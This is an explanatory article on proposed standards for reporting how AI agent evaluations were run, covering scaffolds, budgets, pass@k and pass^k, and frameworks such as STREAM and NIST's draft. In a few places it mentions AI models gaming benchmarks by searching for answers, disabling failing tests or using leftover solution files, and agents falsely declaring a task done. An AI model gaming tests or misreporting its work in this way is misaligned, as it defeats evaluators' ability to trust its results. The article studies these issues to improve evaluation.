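# Proposed standards for disclosing how AI agent evaluations were run

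## Why does an agent's score depend on how the test was run?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on an environment such as a code repository or a shop's order database. To evaluate an agent, a tester has it attempt a set of tasks (a benchmark), checks the results and publishes a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, companies look at them before buying, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack.

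An agent's score depends on both the model and the run conditions, which are everything else that can change the result, such as the software around the model, the computing budget and the rule for counting a crashed run. Researchers, evaluation organisations, developers and standards bodies have drawn up competing lists of the conditions that should be reported with a published score.

Older tests of language models left less room for this, because the tester asked a question and marked the answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that agents act over long stretches, can get stuck in loops, and often use hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a single try. The computer they work on can also affect the result, since an agent with too little memory may fail to install a program that another installs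 without trouble. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, write that two agents with different resource budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

### One task, from request to score

A customer-service task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows how the parts fit together. A second language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, following instructions that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent gets the shop's policy document and 15 tools, seven of which can change the order database. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once. So the agent has to look up the prices, tell Mei that the return would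 save her 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, and process the return.

A language model only produces text, so it can do none of this by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let it act as an agent. When the model writes a request to look up an order, the scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Yao and colleagues mostly used a simple scaffold built on function calling, the ability of many models to write tool requests in a set format. Someone who gave the same model a scaffold that re-reads the policy before every change to the database would be testing a different agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the scaffold and the model together.

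Many sources call the scaffold a harness, but "evaluation harness" usually means the software that sets the tasks, runs the agent and scores the outcome. Calling that software "evaluation code" avoids the confusion.

In Mei's case, the simulated customer ends the attempt by sending a stop signal. Testers normally also set a budget, which is a limit on the tokens, steps, time or money an agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free software framework for running evaluations, offers limits on clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost, which are easy to confuse. According to *Setting Limits*, part of the Inspect documentation, a turn is one call to the model but can add several messages to the conversation, so 30 turns is a looser limit than 30 messages. Clock time includes the minutes an agent spends waiting for an overloaded server, while working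 time excludes them. When an agent hits a limit, Inspect scores the work as it stands, and the result is nearly always "incorrect".

An agent can also end a run itself by declaring the job finished. This declaration is not evidence of success, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) states explicitly about its own "finish" command. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the conversation that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

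The grader, the part of the evaluation code that judges the outcome, does that check. For Mei's task, the final database must match the one correct end state, in which the only change is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain both 54.04 and 41.64. Each of these two checks yields 1 or 0 and the grader multiplies them, so an agent that processes the right return but mentions only one of the amounts scores zero. Grading completes one attempt, which is one full try at a task from a fresh start. The run log, which other sources call a transcript, trajectory or rollout, records step by step what the agent saw and did.

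The tester also needs a reporting rule, the procedure that turns recorded runs into a published score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with four samples: a right answer, a wrong answer, an error during scoring, and an unreadable verdict from the grader. If the run continues after the error, Inspect excludes the last two samples and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the third sample had instead crashed while the agent was still working, and the tester had chosen to score the unfinished work, that sample would count as a failure and the accuracy would be 1/3.

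### One benchmark, several sets of conditions

Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of command-line jobs, such as compiling code or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. These parts determine much of how the test is run, but still leave a lot unspecified.

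*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared scaffolds on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Each agent had one attempt at each of 80 tasks, with an hour per attempt and no live web access, and attempts that ended in errors still counted in the total. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used version 2.1, allowed five hours per attempt and averaged three attempts per task. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used version 2.0 and reported a score on 53 of its 89 tasks. The other 36 were excluded tasks, meaning tasks in a benchmark that the tester did not run or did not count in the reported score. An automated research system had used those 36 to improve its agent, so testing on them again would have inflated the score. All three papers state these conditions openly, but the conditions differ too much for the scores to be compared directly.

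Scores on safety tests also depend on elicitation and on which safeguards are active. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, for instance by rewriting prompts or letting the model reason for longer. A tester who makes little effort may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. Safeguards include refusals, filters, monitors and blocks. A model that refuses every request for help with hacking will score near zero on a hacking benchmark, even if it could do well with the refusals removed.

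When a test measures whether someone can subvert an agent or its safeguards, the result also depends on the attack set, meaning the attacks the tester tried. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can be either the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal or the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attack does. If a tester tries 20 attacks on each of ten tasks, and exactly one attack succeeds on each of five tasks and none on the rest, the rate is 2.5% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

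### Counting attempts

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers often run each task several times. The common summary is pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. pass@1 is the single-attempt rate. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and averages the following over all tasks:

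$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose an agent tries a task five times and succeeds twice. There are ten ways to pick three of the five attempts, and one of them contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 for that task is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of computing 1 − 0.6³ from the observed success rate of 0.4, which gives 0.784, is biased.

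They also give a useful reading of the measure: pass@k is the score of an agent that makes k attempts and has an oracle, one that already knows the tests, pick the best. A programmer with a good test suite has something close to that oracle. A shop does not, and if the agent refunds the wrong order on Monday it is little comfort that it would have got it right on a third try. For work of this kind Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed:

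$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

With k = 1 the two measures are identical. After that they move apart.

A hypothetical agent is tested on a benchmark of 100 tasks. It always solves 40, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the remaining 40. On each of the 20 uncertain tasks, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the chance of three successes is 0.5³ = 0.125.

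| What the tester reports | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt rate (pass@1) | (40 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 | 50% |
| Solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) | (40 + 20 × 0.875) / 100 | 57.5% |
| pass@3 after dropping 10 of the unsolved tasks | (40 + 20 × 0.875) / 90 | 63.9% |
| Solved three times out of three (pass^3) | (40 + 20 × 0.125) / 100 | 42.5% |

All four figures are correct and describe the same agent. A rival that solved 55% of the tasks at the first attempt would be ahead on a like-for-like comparison but would look worse next to 57.5% or 63.9%. Readers can tell the four figures apart only if they are told how many attempts were made, how the attempts were combined and which tasks were left out.

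Dropping the ten tasks might be defensible, since Anthropic advises that a task is most likely broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts. It might also be a way to hide failures, and readers can't tell which from the 63.9% score alone.

The example also shows why the calculation has to be done task by task. Using the overall rate of 50% gives 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but this agent can never get past 60%, however many attempts it has. In Anthropic's illustration, pass@k nears 100% and pass^k nears 0% by the tenth attempt, which fits an agent with the same middling chance on every task. With a mix of easy, uncertain and hopeless tasks, the two measures level off, at 60% and 40% in the example above.

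A tester can switch between most of these figures without a new run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists settings that summarize the same recorded attempts as their average, their best result, the chance of at least one success, or the chance of success every time. A separate setting selects the headline figure.

### Where scores appear, and what a disclosure standard adds

These scores appear in several kinds of publication. Developers usually release a model report, also called a system card or model card, which describes a new model's tests and risks. Leaderboards rank many agents on the same benchmark, and the one that Kapoor and colleagues run shows cost beside accuracy. Papers that introduce a benchmark tend to include a first set of scores. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test other developers' models, also publish results. One is the UK AI Security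 Institute (AISI), whose *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* names pass rates as the main statistics it reports.

Scores from these publications can be hard to compare. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, recall a paper and a blog post that reported scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on a benchmark of software bugs. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they could tell that the scaffolds differed, but not which score to cite.

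A disclosure standard is an agreed list of run conditions that anyone who publishes a result should state, ideally in a fixed format. A standard for running tests well instead sets out what the tester should do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, is mostly of this second type. For example, it advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and to take the final score from another. A tester who ignored that advice but said so would still meet a disclosure standard, while one who followed all of the guide's advice but published only "50%" would not.

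In practice the two overlap. The same guide repeatedly calls for evaluators to document their choices, including whether safeguards were on. It excludes agent evaluations from its scope but notes that many of its practices also apply to them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft covers both language models and agent systems, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results.

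Neither sort of document should lead a reader to confuse disclosure with validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. Mei's task is a small example of a problem with construct validity. The shop's policy requires the customer to confirm a return, but the grader checks only the database and the two amounts, so an agent that skips the confirmation can still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Publishing the grader, the budget and the scaffold would let a reader notice the gap but would not correct the score.

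Cheating creates a similar difficulty. The International Network's guide mentions models that search for a benchmark's answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. A tester could fill in every field of a disclosure form for such a run without knowing that the model had cheated, which is one reason the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST advises evaluators to review run logs for cheating. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust. They note that a paper could earn full marks on their scale even if it used the wrong benchmark for its question or the training set was contaminated.

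## What have researchers proposed that reports should include?

Since 2025, researchers have published at least nine lists of what an evaluation report should contain. The lists mostly cover the same kinds of information but differ a good deal in how much of it they require.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 62% of the tasks on a software benchmark, counting the best of five attempts at each task. The developer adds that the model ran in a Docker container using Inspect's standard ReAct agent, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool use, and had the default prompt, a shell and a web browser. This report would fall short under all three of the most developed proposals, for somewhat different reasons, even though it is fairly informative.

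### STREAM: 28 criteria for dangerous-capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) contains the most detailed list of what reports should include. It applies to benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Leading developers run such tests before a release and describe them in their model reports, but often leave out basic details of the method. The group based its draft on shortcomings it had seen in those reports, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

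| Group | Criteria | What the report has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items, answer format, origin of the answer key, who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, methods used to draw out performance |
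| Model performance | 3 | Summary statistics, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores for comparison, or a reason for having none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have overturned them, forecasts, time for review before release, disagreements |

Some of the 28 are alternatives. For example, three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones.

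Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a longer requirement for full credit, worth one point. Under the proposed standard, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion. The information also has to be in the model report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

The researchers wrote sample answers themselves and found that a few sentences were often enough, so they argue that reporting need not be a lot of work for a safety team with a release deadline. They also supply a three-page template. Their standard covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report lets readers see its flaws.

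Two of the three elicitation criteria deal with run conditions. One covers safeguards, and the other covers everything else in this table:

| Condition | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling strategy | A brief description, such as "best of N responses" | A detailed description, with settings such as temperature (how random the model's output is) |
| Prompts | A brief description | How the testers designed them, with examples if possible |
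| Tools | Whether the model had any; for agents, an outline of the tools and the environment | The same in detail |
| Scaffold | Whether there was one; for agents, what it was or how the testers developed it | The same in detail |
| Resource ceilings | Nothing | The maximum tokens or time |
| Active safeguards | Which were on in each test, and whether the testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't; how far refusals affected the result, where relevant |

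Naming an open-source scaffold or toolset is enough, so the developer in the hypothetical passage would meet the minimum on elicitation methods and get half a point. It would get no points on safeguards, because the passage doesn't mention them.

The remaining elicitation criterion requires a report to state whether the tested version of the model was the one released and whether it had the full set of safeguards. If the developer tested only an earlier or altered version, the report must also estimate how much that version's abilities differ from the released model's to get full credit.

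The budget entry in the table is odd because a developer can get half a point for elicitation without reporting any limits on tokens or time. That may be tolerable for a test of short questions, but not for a test of agents.

The standard encourages developers to show how much set-up choices affect results. One performance criterion covers ablations, meaning results with part of the set-up changed. In the standard's invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with additional scaffolding, a larger resource limit and the best of five responses. The last step changes the resource limit and the sampling strategy together, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the extra 11 points.

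**Sensitive details.** A full account of how testers bypassed a safeguard could help an attacker do the same. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave such details out of the public report without losing points if they give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party. This also applies when only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous. Developers largely decide for themselves what is sensitive, although the standard flags where sensitive details are most likely to come up.

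### What an agent version of STREAM would need

The STREAM paper predicts that the standard will be relatively straightforward to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. The threat descriptions would have to change. Under STREAM's existing clauses for agents, a report on an agent test should give the number of subtasks and explain how the testers judged success. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with the existing version of STREAM.

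The minimum disclosure for agent evaluations should include the agent's budget and the unit it is measured in. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations and found seventeen different units in use. For 90 of the evaluations, it found no statement of whether the agent knew its budget, which matters because an agent that knows it has 20 steps left can plan for that.

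Of the 102 evaluations, 79 counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure. Separating the two matters when someone uses a score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because an agent that ran out of time might succeed with more of it, while one that gave up after a wrong answer probably needs something other than more time. The paper's own minimum list therefore includes the share of attempts that exhausted the budget. It also includes a separate count of attempts in which the agent stopped safely or asked for help, which 58 of the evaluations did not record.

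STREAM includes little about the state of the computer an agent works on. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends fixing and disclosing the operating-system image, the application versions and the scaffold's software packages for agents that operate a desktop. It also recommends declaring a network policy suited to the task, since a blanket ban on network access would make no sense for a task that consists of looking things up. A closed test should include a list of permitted sites, while a test on the live web should include a date and a log of the sources the agent retrieved.

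Finally, STREAM's sample question and answer would have to become something like a run log. Readers would still learn little about hundreds of attempts from a single log. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* recommends releasing step-by-step records for every attempt, or at least counts of what happened at each attempt. Full records had been released for only 20 of the evaluations it examined.

### Five fields and a pilot audit

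Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi started from agents, and from the practical question of whether a reader with a paper and its public code can work out what the researchers ran. They wanted a schema that someone could apply in about an hour per paper without running a model. It has five fields:

- **Benchmark identity:** the benchmark, its version, the subset of tasks, and the version of the grader.
- **Harness specification:** the scaffold and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the environment.
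- **Inference settings:** the model, the software or service that ran it, the sampling settings, the random seed, the date, the number of attempts and how the testers combined them.
- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls, time, and dollars at a stated price.
- **Failure breakdown:** how many tasks the agent failed for each kind of reason, such as a refusal, a loop or a time-out.

Each field scores 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is disclosed. The overall score is the average of the fields that apply. The fields are unweighted to avoid arguments about which matter more, so omitting the failure table lowers the score as much as omitting the scaffold.

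The schema's rules for the environment show how it separates "partial" from "disclosed". Testers usually distribute the environment as a container image, a packaged copy of the software the agent will work with. Identifying the image by a digest, a code computed from its contents, counts as full disclosure. Identifying it by a tag, a label such as "latest", counts as partial, and describing it only in prose counts as absent. A tag is only partial because the publisher can later attach it to a different image, and someone following the paper's instructions would then get different software without warning. A digest always identifies the same image, since any change to the contents changes the code.

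The run date is there for a similar reason. Companies can change the model behind a name such as "gpt-4o", so two papers that used the same name nine months apart may have tested different models.

Other rules require specific numbers. "We evaluated on the test set" is scored as partial if the paper doesn't give the number of tasks. A failure breakdown is scored as absent if the paper only observes that the model often misread screenshots, without giving counts. The hypothetical developer would probably get half marks for identity, harness and inference settings, and nothing for cost or failures, for a score of 0.3.

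Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied the schema to twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older question-and-answer or short coding tests averaged 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the agents or identified its environment by a digest.

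One auditor scored each paper in one pass, and the authors say a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the individual field scores across the whole set of papers. The web versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers didn't load properly, so the auditor scored both from their abstracts and code repositories. Both scored 0.30, which may be partly because the auditor didn't read the full papers.

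The scoring is also uneven. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both name the sampling method, report one attempt per task, and omit the software that ran the open-weight models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. On cost, the paper for MBPP, one of the four older tests, got full marks for reporting training compute, while SWE-bench also reported it and got zero. Raising SWE-bench to 1 on inference settings and cutting MBPP to zero on cost would change the averages to 0.39 and 0.59, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

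The harness field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, does not account for part of the gap, as the paper suggests it might. The agent papers did slightly better on that field than on the five fields overall, and leaving it out would lower their average to 0.36. The paper's guess about cost is more plausible: agents are expensive to run, and publishing the bill makes a result look less attractive.

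A more basic limit is that the audit examined papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them years ago, while most people now see scores elsewhere. The SWE-bench paper, for example, tested models with a single prompt and had no agent scaffold to describe. The audit therefore provides little evidence about current model reports or leaderboards.

The auditor found omissions but no false statements, which supports the researchers' conclusion that software should record the details automatically instead of leaving reviewers to ask for them. The researchers wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agents save a completed form at the end of each run. A companion script checks that the fields have the right type, but it would accept an implausible value, such as a temperature of 999.

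### Evaluation Cards and the state of the public record

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVALUATION CARDS* that developers have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Their system therefore automatically collects information that is already public and shows what is missing.

They derived the schema from a preregistered literature review that narrowed 748 papers to 52. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from these and sorted them with high agreement. Interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (10 according to the abstract) helped identify which items people needed before they could use a result. The resulting framework covers a test from design to publication. The team then removed items unlikely to show up in published documents, such as pilot runs, which left 28 fields, coincidentally the same as the number of criteria in STREAM.

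Software fills the fields from descriptions of benchmarks, a shared repository of results, and catalogues of models. This includes working out what names refer to. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by one source.

Reuel and colleagues set no pass mark and give no grades, and a card with half its fields empty is still valid. The closest thing to a threshold is a reproducibility warning, which appears when a result lacks the temperature or the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also appears when the scaffold, evaluation plan or evaluation limits are missing. The hypothetical developer named its scaffold but none of the other four items, so its card would show a warning listing those four.

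Nearly every result in the database gets that warning. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). The team found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results lacked at least one required item. The evaluation plan and limits were always missing for agent benchmarks. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled.

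For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and third parties, the developers' entries included none of the basic reproducibility details, while the third parties' entries included 16.6% of them on average. The other 98.2% of pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation between runs.

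These figures may overstate how much goes unreported, because a blank means only that the detail did not reach the database. If a developer gives its token limit in an appendix and a leaderboard copies only the score, the database may show a blank. A figure of exactly 100% missing could mean that no evaluator publishes its limits or that none of the sources has a place to put them. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained is empty throughout because the software doesn't extract that information and nobody has volunteered it.

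The monitor is therefore better evidence of what information accompanies a score than of what evaluators recorded elsewhere. This distinction may make little practical difference to someone reading the score on a leaderboard, but it matters a lot to someone deciding what to fix, because the remedy might be a better file format rather than more disclosure.

### Shorter lists

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, reviews 68 papers and presents a short card for general-purpose models. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives each benchmark score with its metric and prompting method. It also has spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

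The researchers tried to fill in cards for three released models but often couldn't complete them. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists a score of 57.6 on a tool-use benchmark, but they couldn't find the metric or the prompting method. The format has no fields for scaffold, budget or attempts, and they leave computing cost to future work. It does include one idea that would suit agents well, which is that developers should publish a way to challenge a reported result, name the team responsible for answering, and commit to a timetable.

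Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give benchmark builders a checklist that includes thirteen items on reporting. Under these items, builders should release the tasks and evaluation code, explain what the benchmark is supposed to measure, estimate the effect of any flaws they could not remove, and give measures of statistical significance and suitable baselines. None of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers assessed met all the reporting items, and the builders of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation.

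τ-bench shows why the flaws and baselines matter. In 38% of its airline tasks the customer wants something impossible, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all therefore scores 38%, which beat an agent built on GPT-4o. No description of the GPT-4o agent's scaffold or budget would have revealed this. A reader needs the score of the agent that does nothing.

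Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a minimum of six items for every agent evaluation:

1. The exact model and its reasoning budget.
2. The scaffold, including memory, tools, retries, any helper agents and any checks on the output.
3. The environment: how it resets, what network access and credentials the agent had, and whether the test affected real people or systems.
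4. Separate counts of outcomes that the agent attempted, technically completed, completed within policy, and had confirmed by an outside check.
5. Repeated trials, cost, delay, human interventions and the severity of failures.
6. An archive of run logs, subject to privacy and security.

The fourth item would show when an agent passed despite skipping the confirmation in Mei Davis's return. Zhu and Cai don't define how much detail is enough for any of the six items, so two evaluators could publish very different reports and both claim to comply.

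*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) is more specific about versions and logs. It recommends reporting the exact code version of the environment and the tasks, and enough of each log for someone to replay the run and find the cause of a failure. It also recommends including confidence intervals, an automatic classification of failures, and the boundary conditions tested. According to the paper, tools for pinning code versions and recording logs already exist, but tools for classifying failures and mapping boundary conditions still need to be built.

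### Where the proposals agree

The table compares six of the proposals on eight run conditions. "Partly" means a proposal covers something close to the condition, or only part of it. A dash means the proposal's main list does not name the condition.

| Proposal | Scaffold | Budget | Attempts | Excluded tasks | Attack set | Safeguards | Cost | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Yes | Full credit only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | — | Partly |
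| Five-field schema (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | — | — | Yes | — |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | — | — | — | Partly |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | — | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Benchmark checklist, reporting items (Zhu and colleagues) | — | — | Partly | — | — | — | — | — |
| Six-item minimum (Zhu and Cai) | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

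Four of the six proposals include the scaffold and the budget. The exceptions are EvalCards, which describes models, and the benchmark checklist, which is for people who build tests. A "yes" under scaffold can mean very different levels of detail. A developer can meet STREAM's minimum by writing "Inspect's ReAct agent". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also want the scaffold's version, the system prompt or its hash, the list of tools, the stopping rule and the digest of the environment image. Only the longer list would give someone enough information to attempt the same run.

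The proposals require surprisingly little information about excluded tasks, considering how easy they are to report. STREAM gives full credit only if the developer explains how it chose a subset. The five-field schema requires only the number of tasks in the subset, so a developer could report 450 tasks out of 500 and get full marks on this point without explaining what happened to the other 50.

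Most of the proposals omit cost, safeguards and the attack set. Two include cost, one fully covers safeguards, and none requires a complete account of the attacks. STREAM covers whether testers tried to bypass the safeguards and how hard they tried, while Zhu and Cai want security claims to include attack outcomes, ordinary task performance, permissions and budget. These omissions probably occur because most of the proposals' authors were thinking about measuring ability rather than resistance to attackers.

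A developer that followed both STREAM and the five-field schema in full would cover six of the eight conditions, but not the attack set or the logs. Omitting the logs is the bigger problem, because outsiders need them to check a developer's claims, such as that an agent had 50 steps and no access to the answers.

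## What do evaluators, developers and standards bodies ask for?

The lists described so far come from researchers. Testers are probably more likely to follow documents published by organisations that run evaluations, commission them or write standards. Compliance with these documents is voluntary, so none of them obliges a developer to report how it ran its own tests.

### NIST's draft and the case for reporting reliability

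The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems.

Evaluators who follow the draft design a test around four aims: comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control, and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). They also document the settings they chose. For agents, the draft covers the design of scaffolds and of the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which an agent works. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the settings also include budgets (in tokens, time and cost) and stopping conditions. That is one commenter's summary, and it does not make clear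 whether evaluators should publish these settings or only choose them carefully.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reviews the draft's reporting practices. Under these practices, evaluators quantify their uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify the claims they base on a score. Some of the wording is soft. For example, evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", which they can do without reporting both. The draft lists releasing run logs only as an "emerging" practice.

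The draft may not change soon. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still referring readers to the January version. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, but it did not mention a reporting template when it announced the draft. Its other recent work on testing is more general. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft whose comment period closed on 6 October, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. NIST's *Outline* of a possible standard for AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature.

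CAISI's advice on cheating is closer to what an agent report needs. CAISI suggests that evaluators standardise expectations about what agents may and may not do on each benchmark. Otherwise, two testers could both report that the agent had web access, even though only one disqualified the attempts in which it looked up the answer. CAISI also encourages evaluators to share how they reviewed run logs when they report agent results.

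The Princeton researchers' main request is for reports to include reliability as well as capability. They divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded requests, changed data formats and failing tools.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell which tasks it is likely to get wrong.
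- **Safety:** how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

An average score can hide large differences in consistency. Suppose two agents average 70% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will solve 70 tasks all five times and the second only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17. A company could give the first agent the 70 tasks it solves and leave the rest to people, but it couldn't divide the work that way with the second.

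The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often handled tool timeouts well but failed when the same request was reworded. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that errors in τ-bench's answer key distorted their measure of predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers used only tasks with verified answers.

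Much of this is a request for more testing, which is harder to grant than a request for more disclosure. To measure robustness, a tester has to reword the prompts and deliberately break some tools. Making five attempts per task also costs about five times as much as making one. An evaluator who has already made several attempts at each task can cover consistency without further testing, by publishing the result of every attempt so that readers can calculate it themselves.

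The researchers also want NIST to treat releasing run logs as a prerequisite for evaluating safety. They had a language model check τ-bench logs against rules such as verifying the customer's identity, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, a pattern the final scores alone would not have shown.

### What the International Network's guide leaves out

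The ten members of the International Network partly agreed on how to report evaluations before they wrote their guide. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, they agree that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. They also want each evaluation described separately, including the elicitation, and consider report templates an effective way to do this. Participants could not agree on how flexible a template should be, given how much evaluations differ.

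This agreement does not independently support the American draft. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI hosted the discussions behind the agreement in December 2025, and the outcome reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. The Network's July 2026 guide also builds explicitly on NIST AI 800-2.

Under the guide, evaluators should keep the full logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, and the inference and scoring settings. The provider matters because companies that serve the same model can offer different context lengths or run it at lower numerical precision. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, which is useful because the final set-up alone doesn't show how many others were tried before it.

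Most of these are instructions to keep records, and an evaluator could follow them without publishing them. The guide does call for publishing some details with the results, including the reasoning effort (how much the model "thinks" before it answers), a measure of uncertainty, and any signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

Disclosure matters more when evaluators follow the guide's advice to tune on one set of questions and score on another. As a starting point, the guide suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The published score on a 100-task benchmark would then cover only 20 to 30 tasks, and a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The guide therefore asks evaluators to document how they divided the tasks and why.

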